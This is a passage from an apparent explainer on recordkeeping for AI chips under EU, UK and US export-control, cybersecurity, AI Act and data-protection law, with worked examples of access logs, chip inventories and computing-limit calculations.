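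The national licensing authority handles such questions. In Germany, this is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). Since the Regulation leaves guidance for individual exporters to the member states, a group with offices in several countries should not assume that one authority's answer binds the others. It should keep a record of the answer it relied on, along with the storage region, the backup settings and a list of who held the keys at the time. A company that keeps its servers and users inside the EU avoids most of the problem, if its provider's staff outside the EU cannot open the files.

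### Renting out computing power

The Regulation does not mention renting out computing power. If a data center in Frankfurt rents a thousand processors to a company in Shanghai, the processors stay in Frankfurt, so no goods are exported. The data center would export something only if it also gave the customer controlled software or technology, such as a downloadable listed design tool.

The best argument for covering the rental is that the definition of technical assistance includes support related to "any other technical service", and renting out computers is a technical service in the everyday sense. However, the definition covers technical support, and its examples are instruction, advice, training, consulting and the transfer of knowledge or skills. A customer who rents a processor by the hour receives none of these. An engineer at the data center who helps the customer tune its training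 run comes much closer to providing technical assistance.

Even if the broad reading were right, the provider would need a license only after its authority had informed it of a weapons or military use. A Chinese parent company would not be enough. The provider would also have to report such a use if it was aware of one. The record duty, however, would apply to every rental of listed chips, which is a broad requirement to infer from four general words.

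Section 744.24 of the EAR, by contrast, can require a license based on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing is supplied. It applies to data centers outside the United States, including those in Europe. The Frankfurt operator might therefore need a US license for its Shanghai customer but not a German one. Determining whether it had complied with US law could depend on usage records that EU export law does not require. BIS has also warned that it will consider measures against countries that tolerate evasion of its rule, such as import restrictions or new license requirements for chips.

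EU controls have more influence when European exporters send chips to a data center outside the EU. Before granting a license, national authorities must consider the intended end use and the risk of diversion, so they can also consider who will use the chips remotely. But the Regulation does not limit how much computing restricted customers can use, or require a data center operator to report later changes in its customers. A license condition could require such reports for a particular sale.

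The Commission must evaluate the whole Regulation between September 2026 and September 2028, and is inviting contributions through its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*. The evaluation would be an obvious occasion to propose a rule on remote computing. For now, the rules for a European provider's customer records come mostly from contracts, security law and American export law.

### The Commission's advice on records and access

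The Commission's 2019 recommendation on internal compliance programs, Recommendation (EU) 2019/1318, deals more directly with a chip company's daily work than Article 27 does. A compliance program is the set of procedures an exporter uses to classify its products, screen its customers and check its own work. The recommendation has separate parts on recordkeeping and on physical and information security.

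The Commission advises companies to find out which records national law requires them to keep and for how long, and to set up a filing system that lets them retrieve those records. It suggests securing controlled software and technology with user access controls, encryption, firewalls, and audit trails and logs. It also advises companies to consider protective measures before they store or send such files through the cloud. Another recommendation, from 2021, is for universities and other research organizations.

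All of this is advice, so a company does not break EU law merely by having no audit trail. The 2019 text also predates the current Regulation, so companies should take their retention periods from Article 27 of the current Regulation.

The advice can become binding through a license. A global license allows one exporter to send a type of item to several customers or countries, and its holder must have a compliance program unless the authority considers one unnecessary. Member states define what the program must contain. A company that describes its access logs to obtain a global license can hardly stop keeping them later, as with the logging plans of BIS's approved data centers. A small exporter with a single individual license may never be required to have a compliance program.

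### Records in the United Kingdom

Great Britain kept the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation (428/2009) when it left the EU, and has amended it since. Article 20, in the version the UK retained, requires much the same export records as the EU now does: a description of the items, their quantity, the names and addresses of the exporter and consignee and, where known, the end use and end user. Companies must keep these records for at least three years from the end of the calendar year in which the export took place. The EU extended its period to five years in 2021, after the UK had left.

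The British definition of an export likewise includes making technology available electronically to people abroad, so a record of who had permission to access the technology is as useful in the UK as in the EU. The regulation the UK inherited from the EU also requires records of brokering of dual-use items to be kept for at least three years.

Companies that use open general export licenses, which cover specified exports without an individual application, have an additional record-keeping duty under the Export Control Order 2008. A license's terms may require more details or a longer retention period, so an exporter should read them before setting a deletion date. A group with offices in both the UK and the EU would find it simpler to keep all its records for the EU's five years.

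UK exporters also have to check more than one list, because the government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) contains a national dual-use list as well as a British version of Annex I. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced plans to update the controls, including those on advanced computing and chipmaking equipment. The government put the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

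The same regulations withdraw an old general authorization, GEA001, in favor of a newer open general license. An exporter that is already registered for GEA001 on 1 December 2026 has four more months, until 1 April 2027, to rely on it. A company in Bristol that exports under it in February 2027 will need proof that it was registered on 1 December 2026, and must keep its records of the export until at least 31 December 2030.

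The EU version of GEA001, however, still applies to exports from Northern Ireland under the EU's dual-use framework, so a Belfast exporter should plan to keep records for the five years the EU requires. For an export in February 2027, that period would end on 31 December 2032.

### A Dutch firm with teams in India and Poland

Suppose a firm in Eindhoven designs an AI processor that entry 3A501 covers. On 1 March 2027, it gives twelve engineers in Bengaluru access to a folder of controlled layouts on a server in Amsterdam, and it withdraws that access on 30 September 2028. On 15 June 2027, it sends 64 finished processors to its test site in Kraków.

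Sharing the folder is an export to India, although the files stay in Amsterdam. The firm needs a license before the administrator changes the permissions. If the engineers work for a wholly owned subsidiary, the firm may be able to use EU007, a general authorization for sharing software and technology within a corporate group. EU007 covers India but excludes some sensitive items and has other conditions, so the firm should confirm with the Dutch authority that its layouts qualify. Otherwise it needs an individual or global license.

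No invoice or waybill will describe this export, so the firm has to create the record. A usable entry would contain:

- the layouts in the folder, with their versions and classification;
- the Indian company's name and address, and the engineers who had access;
- the purpose of the work;
- the license and the dates of access.

"Quantity" has no obvious meaning for a design, but a list of files and versions serves the same purpose. If a colleague adds a new layout to the folder in May 2028, the firm makes that layout available in India too, so the register needs another entry. Unless the file server is linked to the register, nobody is likely to notice that the entry is missing.

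The firm also has to decide when the five years begin. If the export took place when the firm granted access, the first layouts were exported in 2027 and the period ends on 31 December 2032. If the export continued for as long as the engineers had access, the period ends on 31 December 2033. The Regulation does not settle which reading is correct, but storing a permission log for an extra year costs little.

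Shipping the 64 processors is a transfer within the EU, so it needs a license only if the processors are on Annex IV, the shorter list of sensitive items that need one even inside the EU, or if the Netherlands requires one because they are going on to a destination outside the EU. The firm must state clearly on the sales or dispatch papers that the processors are subject to control if they leave the EU. It must keep the papers until 31 December 2030 and show them to the Dutch authority on request, since the transfer began in the Netherlands.

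The Bengaluru engineers might later log in to Kraków and run simulations on the processors, which does not export the chips. But if they can also open controlled layouts stored on the Polish machines, the firm has made those layouts available outside the EU, as it did from Amsterdam. A log that records only computing time would not show this, so the firm needs records of the file permissions at both sites.

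Suppose the Kraków site sends 16 of the processors to Malaysia in February 2032. If the site is a separate Polish company and makes the sale itself, it applies for a license in Poland. If it is a branch of the Dutch firm, the Dutch firm applies to the Dutch authority, which would normally have to consult Poland because the goods are there. The exporter must keep records of the sale until 31 December 2037. But by February 2032 the firm may already have deleted the papers from the 2027 transfer, which link these 16 processors to the original 64.

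## Security logs and personal-data limits for European data centers

EU cybersecurity law requires data centers to log who signs in to their machines, mainly through the NIS2 Directive of 2022 and a regulation that the Commission adopted under it in 2024. EU export law requires companies to register their exports, but not to log these sign-ins. Many entries in the security logs identify people, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits how long a company may keep them and with whom it may share them. American officials may want a European operator of US chips to keep named users' logs for longer than European law allows.

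### Which companies NIS2 covers

The NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for 18 critical sectors, according to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. These include digital infrastructure, which covers cloud computing and data center services. It generally applies to companies with at least 50 employees, and to smaller ones if their annual turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A cloud or data center company from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state if it offers its services in the EU.

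Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) reproduces the definition of a cloud computing service, which covers "broad remote access to a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Renting out AI chips over a network fits this definition. A company that rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers provides a data center service.

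A chip designer that runs a server room for its own engineers does not provide cloud or data center services under NIS2, because the Directive's preamble excludes in-house data centers. The Eindhoven firm in the earlier example might come under NIS2 as a maker of electronic products, but the detailed logging rules for cloud and data center providers would not apply to it.

Member states must write the Directive into national law, so some details differ between countries. The 2024 regulation applies directly to the providers it covers, with the same text in every member state.

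### What providers must log

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) requires providers to monitor and log activity on their systems to detect security incidents. A provider first assesses its risks, then uses the results to decide which equipment to log. The regulation lists twelve kinds of information that the logs must include "where appropriate". The table shows the ones most relevant to AI chips.

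| Kind of log | Possible entry in an AI data center | What an export investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ins and access to systems | A customer's account signed in at 09:14 from a German network address | The customer's ultimate parent |
| New users and wider permissions | An administrator let the account use a second cluster | The number of chips in the cluster and their TPP |
| Administrators' access and actions | A technician changed the software that assigns chips to jobs | The reason for the change |
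| Use of system resources | A server's chips ran at 90 percent of capacity all night | The customer using them |
| Physical access | A contractor entered the server hall at 14:00 | The machines the contractor handled |
| Stopping or pausing a log | Logging stopped on 40 servers for two hours | The jobs that ran in that time |

The words "where appropriate" give providers some freedom, but the Commission expects a provider that leaves something out to document its reasons. An operator that does not log the use of its chips at all should therefore have a written explanation. Part 762 of the EAR contains no similar expectation.

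The entry on system resources comes closest to a usage record. Unexplained heavy use can be a sign that an intruder is running jobs, and a provider can detect it from each machine's usage figures without recording which customer had the machine. The regulation does not mention allocation logs. A provider that wants to show who used its chips has to combine the security log with the allocation log it keeps for billing.

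#### Accounts, doors and inventories

The rules are stricter for privileged accounts, which can change how a system works. Providers must set up separate accounts for system administration, restrict each person's privileges as far as possible and log everything done through those accounts. Each user identity must belong to one person unless the business needs a shared account and someone has approved and documented the arrangement. Limiting shared accounts in this way would spare investigators much of the uncertainty about who took an action.

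"Users" include companies as well as people, so customers' accounts count, but the regulation does not ask providers to identify a customer's parent company.

Providers must also keep a register of the access rights they have granted and log changes to those rights. The register resembles the permission record a company needs when it makes controlled designs available outside the EU, but it may list whole systems instead of individual files.

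The regulation requires buildings to have secure perimeters, entry controls and continuous monitoring for unauthorized access. Unlike the Texas university's rules, it does not require visitors to state their purpose. A front-door log might also be of little help in identifying who removed a server from a particular rack.

The provider must also keep a complete, accurate and up-to-date inventory, and record changes to it so that others can trace them. The preamble suggests listing a unique identifier and a location for each asset. EU security law is therefore clearer than Part 762 about whether a data center needs an inventory log. However, the provider chooses the level of detail, and a provider that lists an entire cluster as a single asset might not notice that eight servers are missing.

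#### Review and protection

Providers must review their logs regularly and, where appropriate, set thresholds that trigger an alarm. The non-binding *Technical Implementation Guidance* (ENISA, 2025) suggests an alarm when three accounts are locked out within 15 minutes, or when traffic on one network port rises by more than 50% within 10 minutes. Such alarms catch break-ins, but neither would go off if a Chinese customer used a valid account to double its order from 500 chips to 1,000, even though the increase could take the operator over the US limit.

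The logs need protection from unauthorized access and changes. Providers have to back them up, synchronize clocks and keep spare logging systems in case one fails. ENISA also suggests hashing, which computes a short fingerprint from a file's contents, so the fingerprint changes if anyone alters them. These precautions also help export investigators, since a log that an administrator could have edited is weak evidence.

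### No fixed retention period

Providers must keep security logs for "a predefined period", but the Commission did not set its length. Each provider's security policy, which management approves, must list the documents it keeps and for how long. One provider could keep sign-in logs for 90 days and another with an identical cluster could keep them for two years, and both could comply.

ENISA advises providers to base the period on business needs, their risk assessment and their legal obligations, and to delete the data when it ends. It also advises keeping backup logs for at least as long as the interval between reviews. (A line in its list of evidence has this the wrong way round.)

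The reference to legal obligations matters if an access log also serves as an export record. If a provider relies on part of its log to meet the five-year record-keeping duty in Article 27, it needs to exempt that part from a 90-day deletion rule. The rest of the log does not become an export record just because the same software produced it.

### The AI Act's six-month logs

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets a minimum retention period of six months for the logs of high-risk AI systems, not for data center logs in general. Some high-risk systems are listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and border control. Others are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or are such products themselves.

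Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems perform. Article 19 requires the provider, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period.

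Suppose a company in Milan uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and the system runs on rented chips in Frankfurt. The system's logs might show when it ranked an applicant and whether a recruiter overruled it, but they need not show which chips did the calculation. The Frankfurt operator has no duty under these articles because it only supplies computing and is neither the provider nor the deployer of the system. These articles also do not require an access log when a developer trains a chatbot on 10,000 chips in the same building.

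A data center operator can still be a deployer of a high-risk system. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, and the preamble's examples include a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centers. An operator using AI for this purpose would have to keep the system's logs for six months, but those logs would record fires and false alarms.

The duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

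| High-risk systems | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

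The 2026 amendments also let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, order companies to keep whatever data it needs to assess compliance. This power covers AI systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, as well as those in very large online platforms and search engines. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, so it will sometimes need an order to stop a company from deleting its logs after six months. The office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so an export authority cannot count on receiving it.

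#### Documenting the computing used for training

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots, are more relevant to chips. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers must document the computing used to train these models (for example, as a number of operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk.

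The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has the capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer with 8,000 chips would reach that total in about 36 days, based on the figures used earlier for one server (10^15 operations per second per chip at 40 percent utilization).

The developer has to document the total computing used to train the model, but Annex XI does not require the chips' serial numbers, the data center's address or the names of the people who had access. A data center that only rents out the chips has no duty to document the total. The AI Office could use the data center's allocation log to check the developer's figure, if it could obtain the log. A Shanghai developer that trains a model in Frankfurt and never offers it in the EU would not have to document the computing.

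### Personal data in the logs

While drafting the 2024 regulation, the Commission consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent authority that advises on the privacy effects of EU legislation. The EDPS's *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* (2024) list network addresses in log files and device identifiers among the data that may be personal. The GDPR applies to such data even when another law requires the log.

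Facts about companies, like a German manufacturer's use of 400 chips in June, are generally not personal data. The GDPR therefore does not cover most of the facts that decide whether an operator has exceeded the US computing limit, such as customers' parent companies, chip counts and dates. It does cover most sign-in logs, because a record that one of the manufacturer's engineers signed in at 09:14 identifies her. Replacing her name with an account number does not change this as long as the operator can look up whose account it is.

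#### Legal basis and purpose

A company needs a legal basis for keeping personal data. It can rely on its legal obligation for logs that NIS2 or the 2024 regulation requires. For other logs, it will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", which means showing that it needs the data and that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

Under the GDPR, a legal obligation is a basis for keeping personal data only if it arises under EU or member-state law. Even if Part 762 of the US export regulations requires an operator to keep a sign-in log for five years, the operator needs another legal basis for keeping it in Europe.

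The company also has to specify its purposes when it collects the data. If it tells users that it logs sign-ins for security and later uses the logs to prove compliance with export rules, it must show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. A company that expects to use its logs for both purposes would do better to tell users from the start.

#### Minimization and storage

The GDPR allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The regulation sets no standard number of days. Because the US limit depends on how many chips each company could use, an operator rarely needs to know which employee signed in on a given day two years ago. ENISA advises providers to avoid keeping unnecessary personal data in logs, to use pseudonyms where possible, and to delete old data regularly.

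The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) suggest that an operator often could not keep every named sign-in for five years in case BIS asks for the records. The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, draws on a 2023 judgment against Meta to explain that a private company cannot claim a legitimate interest in storing data preventively for law enforcement if this is unrelated to its own commercial activities.

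The operator's best reply is that keeping the logs is related to its business because it needs export licenses to obtain and use the chips. That reply is strong if a license requires the operator to identify remote users by name, but weak if the operator has no such license and all its customers are European manufacturers. Even an operator with a license would have to explain why records about companies were not enough.

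#### Monitoring employees

Logs of administrators' actions that would expose an intruder can also show when a technician took a break and how long each repair took. A company that collected these logs for security would find it hard to defend using them to rate the technician's performance.

Member states can add their own rules on employees' data. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, has a say when an employer introduces equipment that can monitor their behavior, and Dutch works councils have similar rights. Employers can seldom rely on employees' consent, because few employees feel free to refuse. Advance notice also matters. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had monitored his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the employer had warned him.

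US export law can lead a European company to hold more data about its employees. For example, a Dutch company might screen employees for contacts with Country Group D:5 so that it can share US technology with them. It has to justify that screening under the GDPR, and it can't rely on the US rule as a legal obligation. The screening would be easier to justify if it covered only employees who need the technology. Singling out employees by nationality could also raise problems under discrimination law.

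### When a US agency asks for named users

Suppose an operator in Frankfurt runs 2,000 advanced AI chips under a BIS license that limits the computing it may supply to Chinese companies. The operator keeps sign-in logs for 12 months and allocation logs for five years. On 1 June 2029, BIS emails the operator asking for the names of everyone who has used a Shanghai developer's account since January 2028, and tells it not to delete the logs.

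The sign-in entries from before June 2028 have been deleted. Whether the deletion broke US law depends on the license and on the disputed catch-all provision in Part 762. If the license required the operator to keep those entries, the GDPR would not necessarily be a defense under US law.

The operator should suspend deletion of the remaining entries for that account. Storing them is still processing under the GDPR, but holding one account's logs for a specific inquiry is much easier to justify than keeping everyone's logs for five years. Justifying the hold gets harder over time, because the US hold lasts until the agency agrees in writing to end it, while under the GDPR the operator must be able to justify the storage for as long as it continues. The operator should ask BIS for a release once the inquiry appears to be over.

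#### Sending the names to BIS

Handing the logs to a foreign authority is harder than keeping them. Article 48 of the GDPR covers orders from foreign courts and authorities to disclose personal data. The European Data Protection Board applies it to any official request, whatever the agency calls it, so an emailed request from BIS is covered. Such a request is enforceable in the EU only under an international agreement, and it does not by itself give the company a legal basis for answering.

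The European Data Protection Board applies a two-step test. The operator needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and one of the GDPR's grounds for sending personal data outside the EU. It must meet both requirements even if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens a penalty for refusing.

An agreement that let BIS send requests directly to European companies could satisfy both, but the board knows of few such agreements. Where a treaty provides for cooperation between governments, a company should generally refer the foreign agency to its own national authority. The EU and the United States have a mutual legal assistance agreement for criminal matters, so US prosecutors could ask Germany for the names, but that route is less suitable for a routine license check.

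Without an agreement, the operator has few ways to pass the first step. The board says the operator cannot rely on a contract with the user and that consent is usually inappropriate. It accepts that legitimate interests might suffice in exceptional circumstances, but in an earlier opinion on law enforcement requests it concluded that users' interests would outweigh a company's wish to avoid foreign penalties.

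The second step is no easier, because the Commission's 2023 adequacy decision allows transfers only to American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and so does not cover BIS, a government agency. The board interprets the exceptions for important public interests and legal claims narrowly and regards them as mainly for occasional transfers. If BIS had started proceedings against the operator, the exception for legal claims might cover the names the operator needed for its defense. A license condition requiring a list of every individual user twice a year would fit these exceptions badly, because the transfers would be routine. The six-monthly inventories that BIS requires from validated end users are much less of a problem, since they list chips rather than individual users.

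#### American parents and customers' own logs

If a California company owns the Frankfurt operator, BIS can send its request to the parent. The board considers this outside Article 48 because BIS is dealing with a company in its own country. But if the parent then asks its subsidiary for the logs, sending them is still a transfer that has to pass both steps. The adequacy decision may help with the second step if the parent has joined the framework, but the subsidiary still needs a legal basis for the first. The parent may face a subpoena while it waits for the logs.

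The outcome also depends on whose data the operator holds. The operator normally decides for itself how to use its billing and security logs. If it stores the Shanghai developer's list of users on the developer's behalf, it is a "processor" of that list. It would then have to tell the developer about the request without undue delay and should follow the developer's instructions, unless EU or national law prohibits this on important grounds of public interest. BIS may not want the operator to alert the subject of its inquiry.

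#### Answering without names

The operator can give BIS much of what it needs without naming individuals: the developer's ultimate parent, the number and type of chips the developer could use, and the dates. This should be enough to check compliance with the license's limit on computing. Names matter more if BIS suspects that the account's users work for someone else, such as a military institute.

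Other rules can restrict the sharing of information about companies. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. This requirement applies less clearly to a provider's own invoices than to its customers' files. The provider may also have promised the developer confidentiality in their contract.

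BIS cannot make a German court enforce a request it sends by email, but it can refuse the operator's next license application. The operator is therefore most likely to avoid the conflict if, before accepting a license, it asks for conditions it can meet with records about companies rather than individuals.

### Data centers in the United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before NIS2 was adopted, so neither the Directive nor the 2024 regulation applies there. Cloud providers instead have security duties under the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) identifies the Information Commissioner as their regulator. The Commissioner also enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, so one regulator oversees both cloud providers' security and their handling of personal data in logs. The 2018 regulations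 require appropriate and proportionate security measures but have no equivalent of the EU's list of twelve kinds of log.

A company that only houses other companies' servers is not a cloud provider, so rules for cloud providers do not cover it. The UK government plans to close this gap with the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which would make data centers an essential service. Operators above a certain size would have to take proportionate security measures and to notify and provide information to Ofcom, the communications regulator.

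Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* gives the bill's threshold as 1 megawatt of rated capacity for computing equipment, or 10 megawatts for a data center that serves only its owner's business. If a server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, 1 megawatt can power around 800 chips. The US limit on supplying Chinese companies is reached at 750 chips, so a British data center could exceed that limit and still be just below the bill's threshold.

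The bill originally made Ofcom and the technology secretary joint regulators. In February 2026, the government proposed amendments making Ofcom the sole regulator, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). The bill had not become law by May, when the government carried it over into the new session of Parliament, according to DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). In *Regulating data centres*, Gowling WLG expected the bill to receive Royal Assent later in 2026. Its duties would still begin only after further legislation, and the government would have to write new codes of practice. Any detailed rules on logging would most likely appear in those codes.

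## Building a log and a retention schedule that can answer a regulator

There is no official template for a chip log, so each company has to design its own. The simplest starting point is the questions an inspector is likely to ask: where a particular chip is, which customer was using it on a given date, who owns that customer, and how much computing power the customer had.

Take an operator that rents out Nvidia H100 chips from two sites in Malaysia, one in Johor and one in Kuala Lumpur. On 1 June 2027 it assigns a chip to the local subsidiary of a Beijing robotics company. A record of that assignment might look like this, with invented details:

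| Field | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | Chip 1650223, in server 0417 | Whether this is the chip in the export papers |
| Model and TPP | H100, module version; 15,832 | How much the chip adds to the customer's total |
| Classification | 4A090 | Which controls cover it |
| License number | The license or exception used for the import | Which conditions apply |
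| Site | Kuala Lumpur, hall B, rack 14 | Where to find it |
| Account | 20418 | Who could use it |
| Verified identity | Registered name and company number, checked 12 May 2027 | Who stands behind the account |
| Ultimate parent | Robotics company, Beijing, checked 12 May 2027 | Whether the customer counts toward the US limit |
| Reseller | None | Whether someone else may be using the chip |
| Allocation start | 31 May 2027, 16:00 UTC (midnight in Malaysia) | When access began |
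| Allocation end | Open | When access ended |

The operator does not have to write all of this each time it assigns a chip. It can keep separate registers of chips, customers and accounts, and refer to their entries by number in the allocation log. But the registers then have to keep their old entries. If staff overwrite the site when a server moves from Johor to Kuala Lumpur, the log will show all the server's earlier jobs in the wrong city.

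### Getting the details of the chip right

A server has a serial number, and so does each chip inside it. When a chip fails, a technician may replace it and send the old one back to the manufacturer, perhaps in another country, while the label on the server stays the same. A log that lists only servers would miss both the new chip and the shipment of the old one. Management software can read identifiers from the chips themselves, which is better evidence than a label, which can be faked. The alleged Super Micro scheme, for example, relied on dummy machines with convincing labels.

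The model name also has to be exact. Nvidia has sold the H100 as a module for large AI servers and as a slower card that fits a standard expansion slot. The card has a TPP of about 12,100, so 800 cards come to 9,680,000, well under the US limit of 12,000,000, while 800 modules exceed it. The speed on a data sheet can also be misleading, because Nvidia often prints one that assumes the chip can skip many zeros in a calculation, which is twice the figure BIS uses for TPP.

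An operator that searches its inventory only for classifications 3A090 and 4A090 can undercount the chips that section 744.24 covers. Morrison Foerster points out that the section also covers entries ending in ".z", such as 5A992.z. These are products that BIS lists elsewhere, in the case of 5A992.z because of their encryption, but that are as powerful as the items in 3A090 or 4A090.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China, but BIS still applies a presumption of denial to reexports, including exports from abroad. An H200 in a Singapore warehouse is therefore much less likely to get a license for Shanghai than one in California. The inventory should record the country each chip was shipped from as well as the country where it was made.

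### Connecting records from different companies

SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has long found that suppliers ship more AI chips than data centers outside China report installing. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. They also find that China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China.

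Part of that gap comes from how the two governments count. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues infer from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade that many of the machines are AI servers. This is good evidence that chips are reaching China through third countries, but it cannot identify individual chips. Some of the chips missing from the installation figures may be running lawfully in data centers whose operators never announced them.

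An operator can find out whether any of its own chips are missing by doing a stock count. If the Malaysian operator had 2,000 chips in January, received 400 and returned 16 faulty ones, it should have 2,384. If it can find only 2,376, eight are missing, which could mean one missing server. The serial numbers would show which one, and the inventory log would show when someone last recorded it in place.

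The count is harder when several companies share a site. In its January 2025 rule, since rescinded, BIS split its program for approved data centers partly to reflect this. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, run the computer security and use the computing. Each may keep accurate records but use its own names. The landlord's door log might refer to "cage 6", the chip owner's inventory to server 0417 and the cloud provider's allocation log to "node-east-88". To follow a chip from the door to the customer, someone must keep a dated list linking these names.

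The companies should agree to use the serial number as a common reference before the servers arrive. Their contracts should also specify how long each party keeps its share of the records and what happens to them if that party leaves the site or goes out of business. Otherwise, a cloud provider that rents space for two years could leave with the only allocation log.

### Two customers and 800 chips

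Suppose a Shanghai developer starts renting 500 H100 modules in Johor on 1 April 2027, and the robotics company's subsidiary starts renting 300 in Kuala Lumpur on 1 June. The companies are unrelated, but the two sites count as linked because the operator's software moves jobs between them.

An H100 module performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The operator can supply 757 of these chips without exceeding the limit of 12,000,000. The 758th takes the total to 12,000,656.

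- Shanghai developer: 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000
- Robotics company: 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600
- Both together: 12,665,600

Whether the operator needs a license depends on whether the limit applies to each restricted customer or to all of them combined. That question is unsettled, so the next table gives the result under both readings and shows how it changes with the facts.

| Facts | Separate limit for each customer | Combined limit |
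|---|---|---|
| Unrelated customers, linked sites | Below | Above |
| Unrelated customers, sites not linked | Below | Below |
| Same ultimate parent, linked sites | Probably above | Above |
| Unrelated customers, linked sites, rentals at different times | Below | Below |

If the limit is separate, the operator's most important evidence is the ownership file, which has to show that the two customers do not belong to the same group. The allocation log then shows that neither had more than 757 chips at once. If the limit is combined, the ownership file matters less, because both parents are in China. The operator would instead need to establish when the rentals began to overlap and whether the sites were linked on that date, using the start times in the allocation log and the network and scheduling settings for June 2027.

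On the combined reading, the operator needs a license before it gives the robotics company its 300 chips. Without one, it could offer 257, which brings the total to exactly 757. It could also stop sharing work between the sites, as long as the change is real and it keeps a dated record.

TPP is a rate, so the operator should track the highest total at any moment and recalculate it whenever an allocation begins or ends. A monthly average can hide a breach. For example, if the robotics company rented its 300 chips for only three days in June, it would average 30 chips for the month. Adding the developer's 500 chips would give an average total TPP of 8,390,960, which looks safe, even though the actual total would have been above 12 million for those three days.

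It should also count chips that a customer could use but has left idle, because BIS's rule controls "access" to computing power. Many cloud accounts have a quota, the most a customer can use without asking for more. A customer with a quota of 400 chips who has never used more than 50 could start using the other 350 overnight. A log of quota changes shows how many chips each customer could use, and quotas that add up to less than 758 are good evidence that the operator meant to stay below the limit.

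If a reseller doesn't disclose its customers, the operator can only calculate a range for the restricted total. For example, if the developer had 600 chips and the reseller had the other 200, the restricted total could be anywhere from 9,499,200 to 12,665,600. The operator could count all 200 as restricted until the reseller provides its customers' names, or at least the headquarters and chip count of each customer's group.

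All these calculations use the same basic facts, and the operator should keep those facts even if it also saves the totals, because governments change what they measure. One license exception in the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule capped the TPP that a recipient could import in a calendar year (at 26,900,000, according to Kelley Drye), whereas section 744.24 limits what a data center supplies. A company that had saved only its annual import totals could not calculate the new figure from them.

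### What to keep, summarize or delete

The allocation log takes up little space. Measurements of how hard each chip is working take up far more, as these illustrative figures for a data center with 10,000 chips show:

| Log | Assumptions | Storage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization samples | Each chip every 10 seconds, 200 bytes a sample | 6.3 terabytes |
| Hourly summaries | Each chip every hour, 200 bytes a summary | 17.5 gigabytes |
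| Allocation records | 5,000 a day, 1 kilobyte each | 1.8 gigabytes |

The samples need about 3,500 times as much space as the allocation records. Even if every chip were reassigned once an hour, the allocation log would take up only 88 gigabytes a year, about a seventieth of the space the samples need.

The best reasons to delete samples are that they help answer few of an inspector's questions and can reveal a customer's business, such as when it trained a model and for how long. They also do not affect the TPP calculation, since a chip has the same TPP whether it is busy or idle. Storage cost is a weak reason to delete anything here. Five years of samples would come to about 32 terabytes, which fits on two large hard drives before backups and costs almost nothing compared with 10,000 AI chips.

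Utilization samples help catch errors and lies in the allocation log. If the log lists 64 chips as unassigned while the samples show them running at 90 percent, someone is using chips without a record. The operator should make this comparison before it replaces the samples with hourly averages, and keep the original samples wherever the two disagree. An hourly average of 50 percent could mean a full load for half an hour or a half load for the whole hour, and the operator cannot tell which from the average alone.

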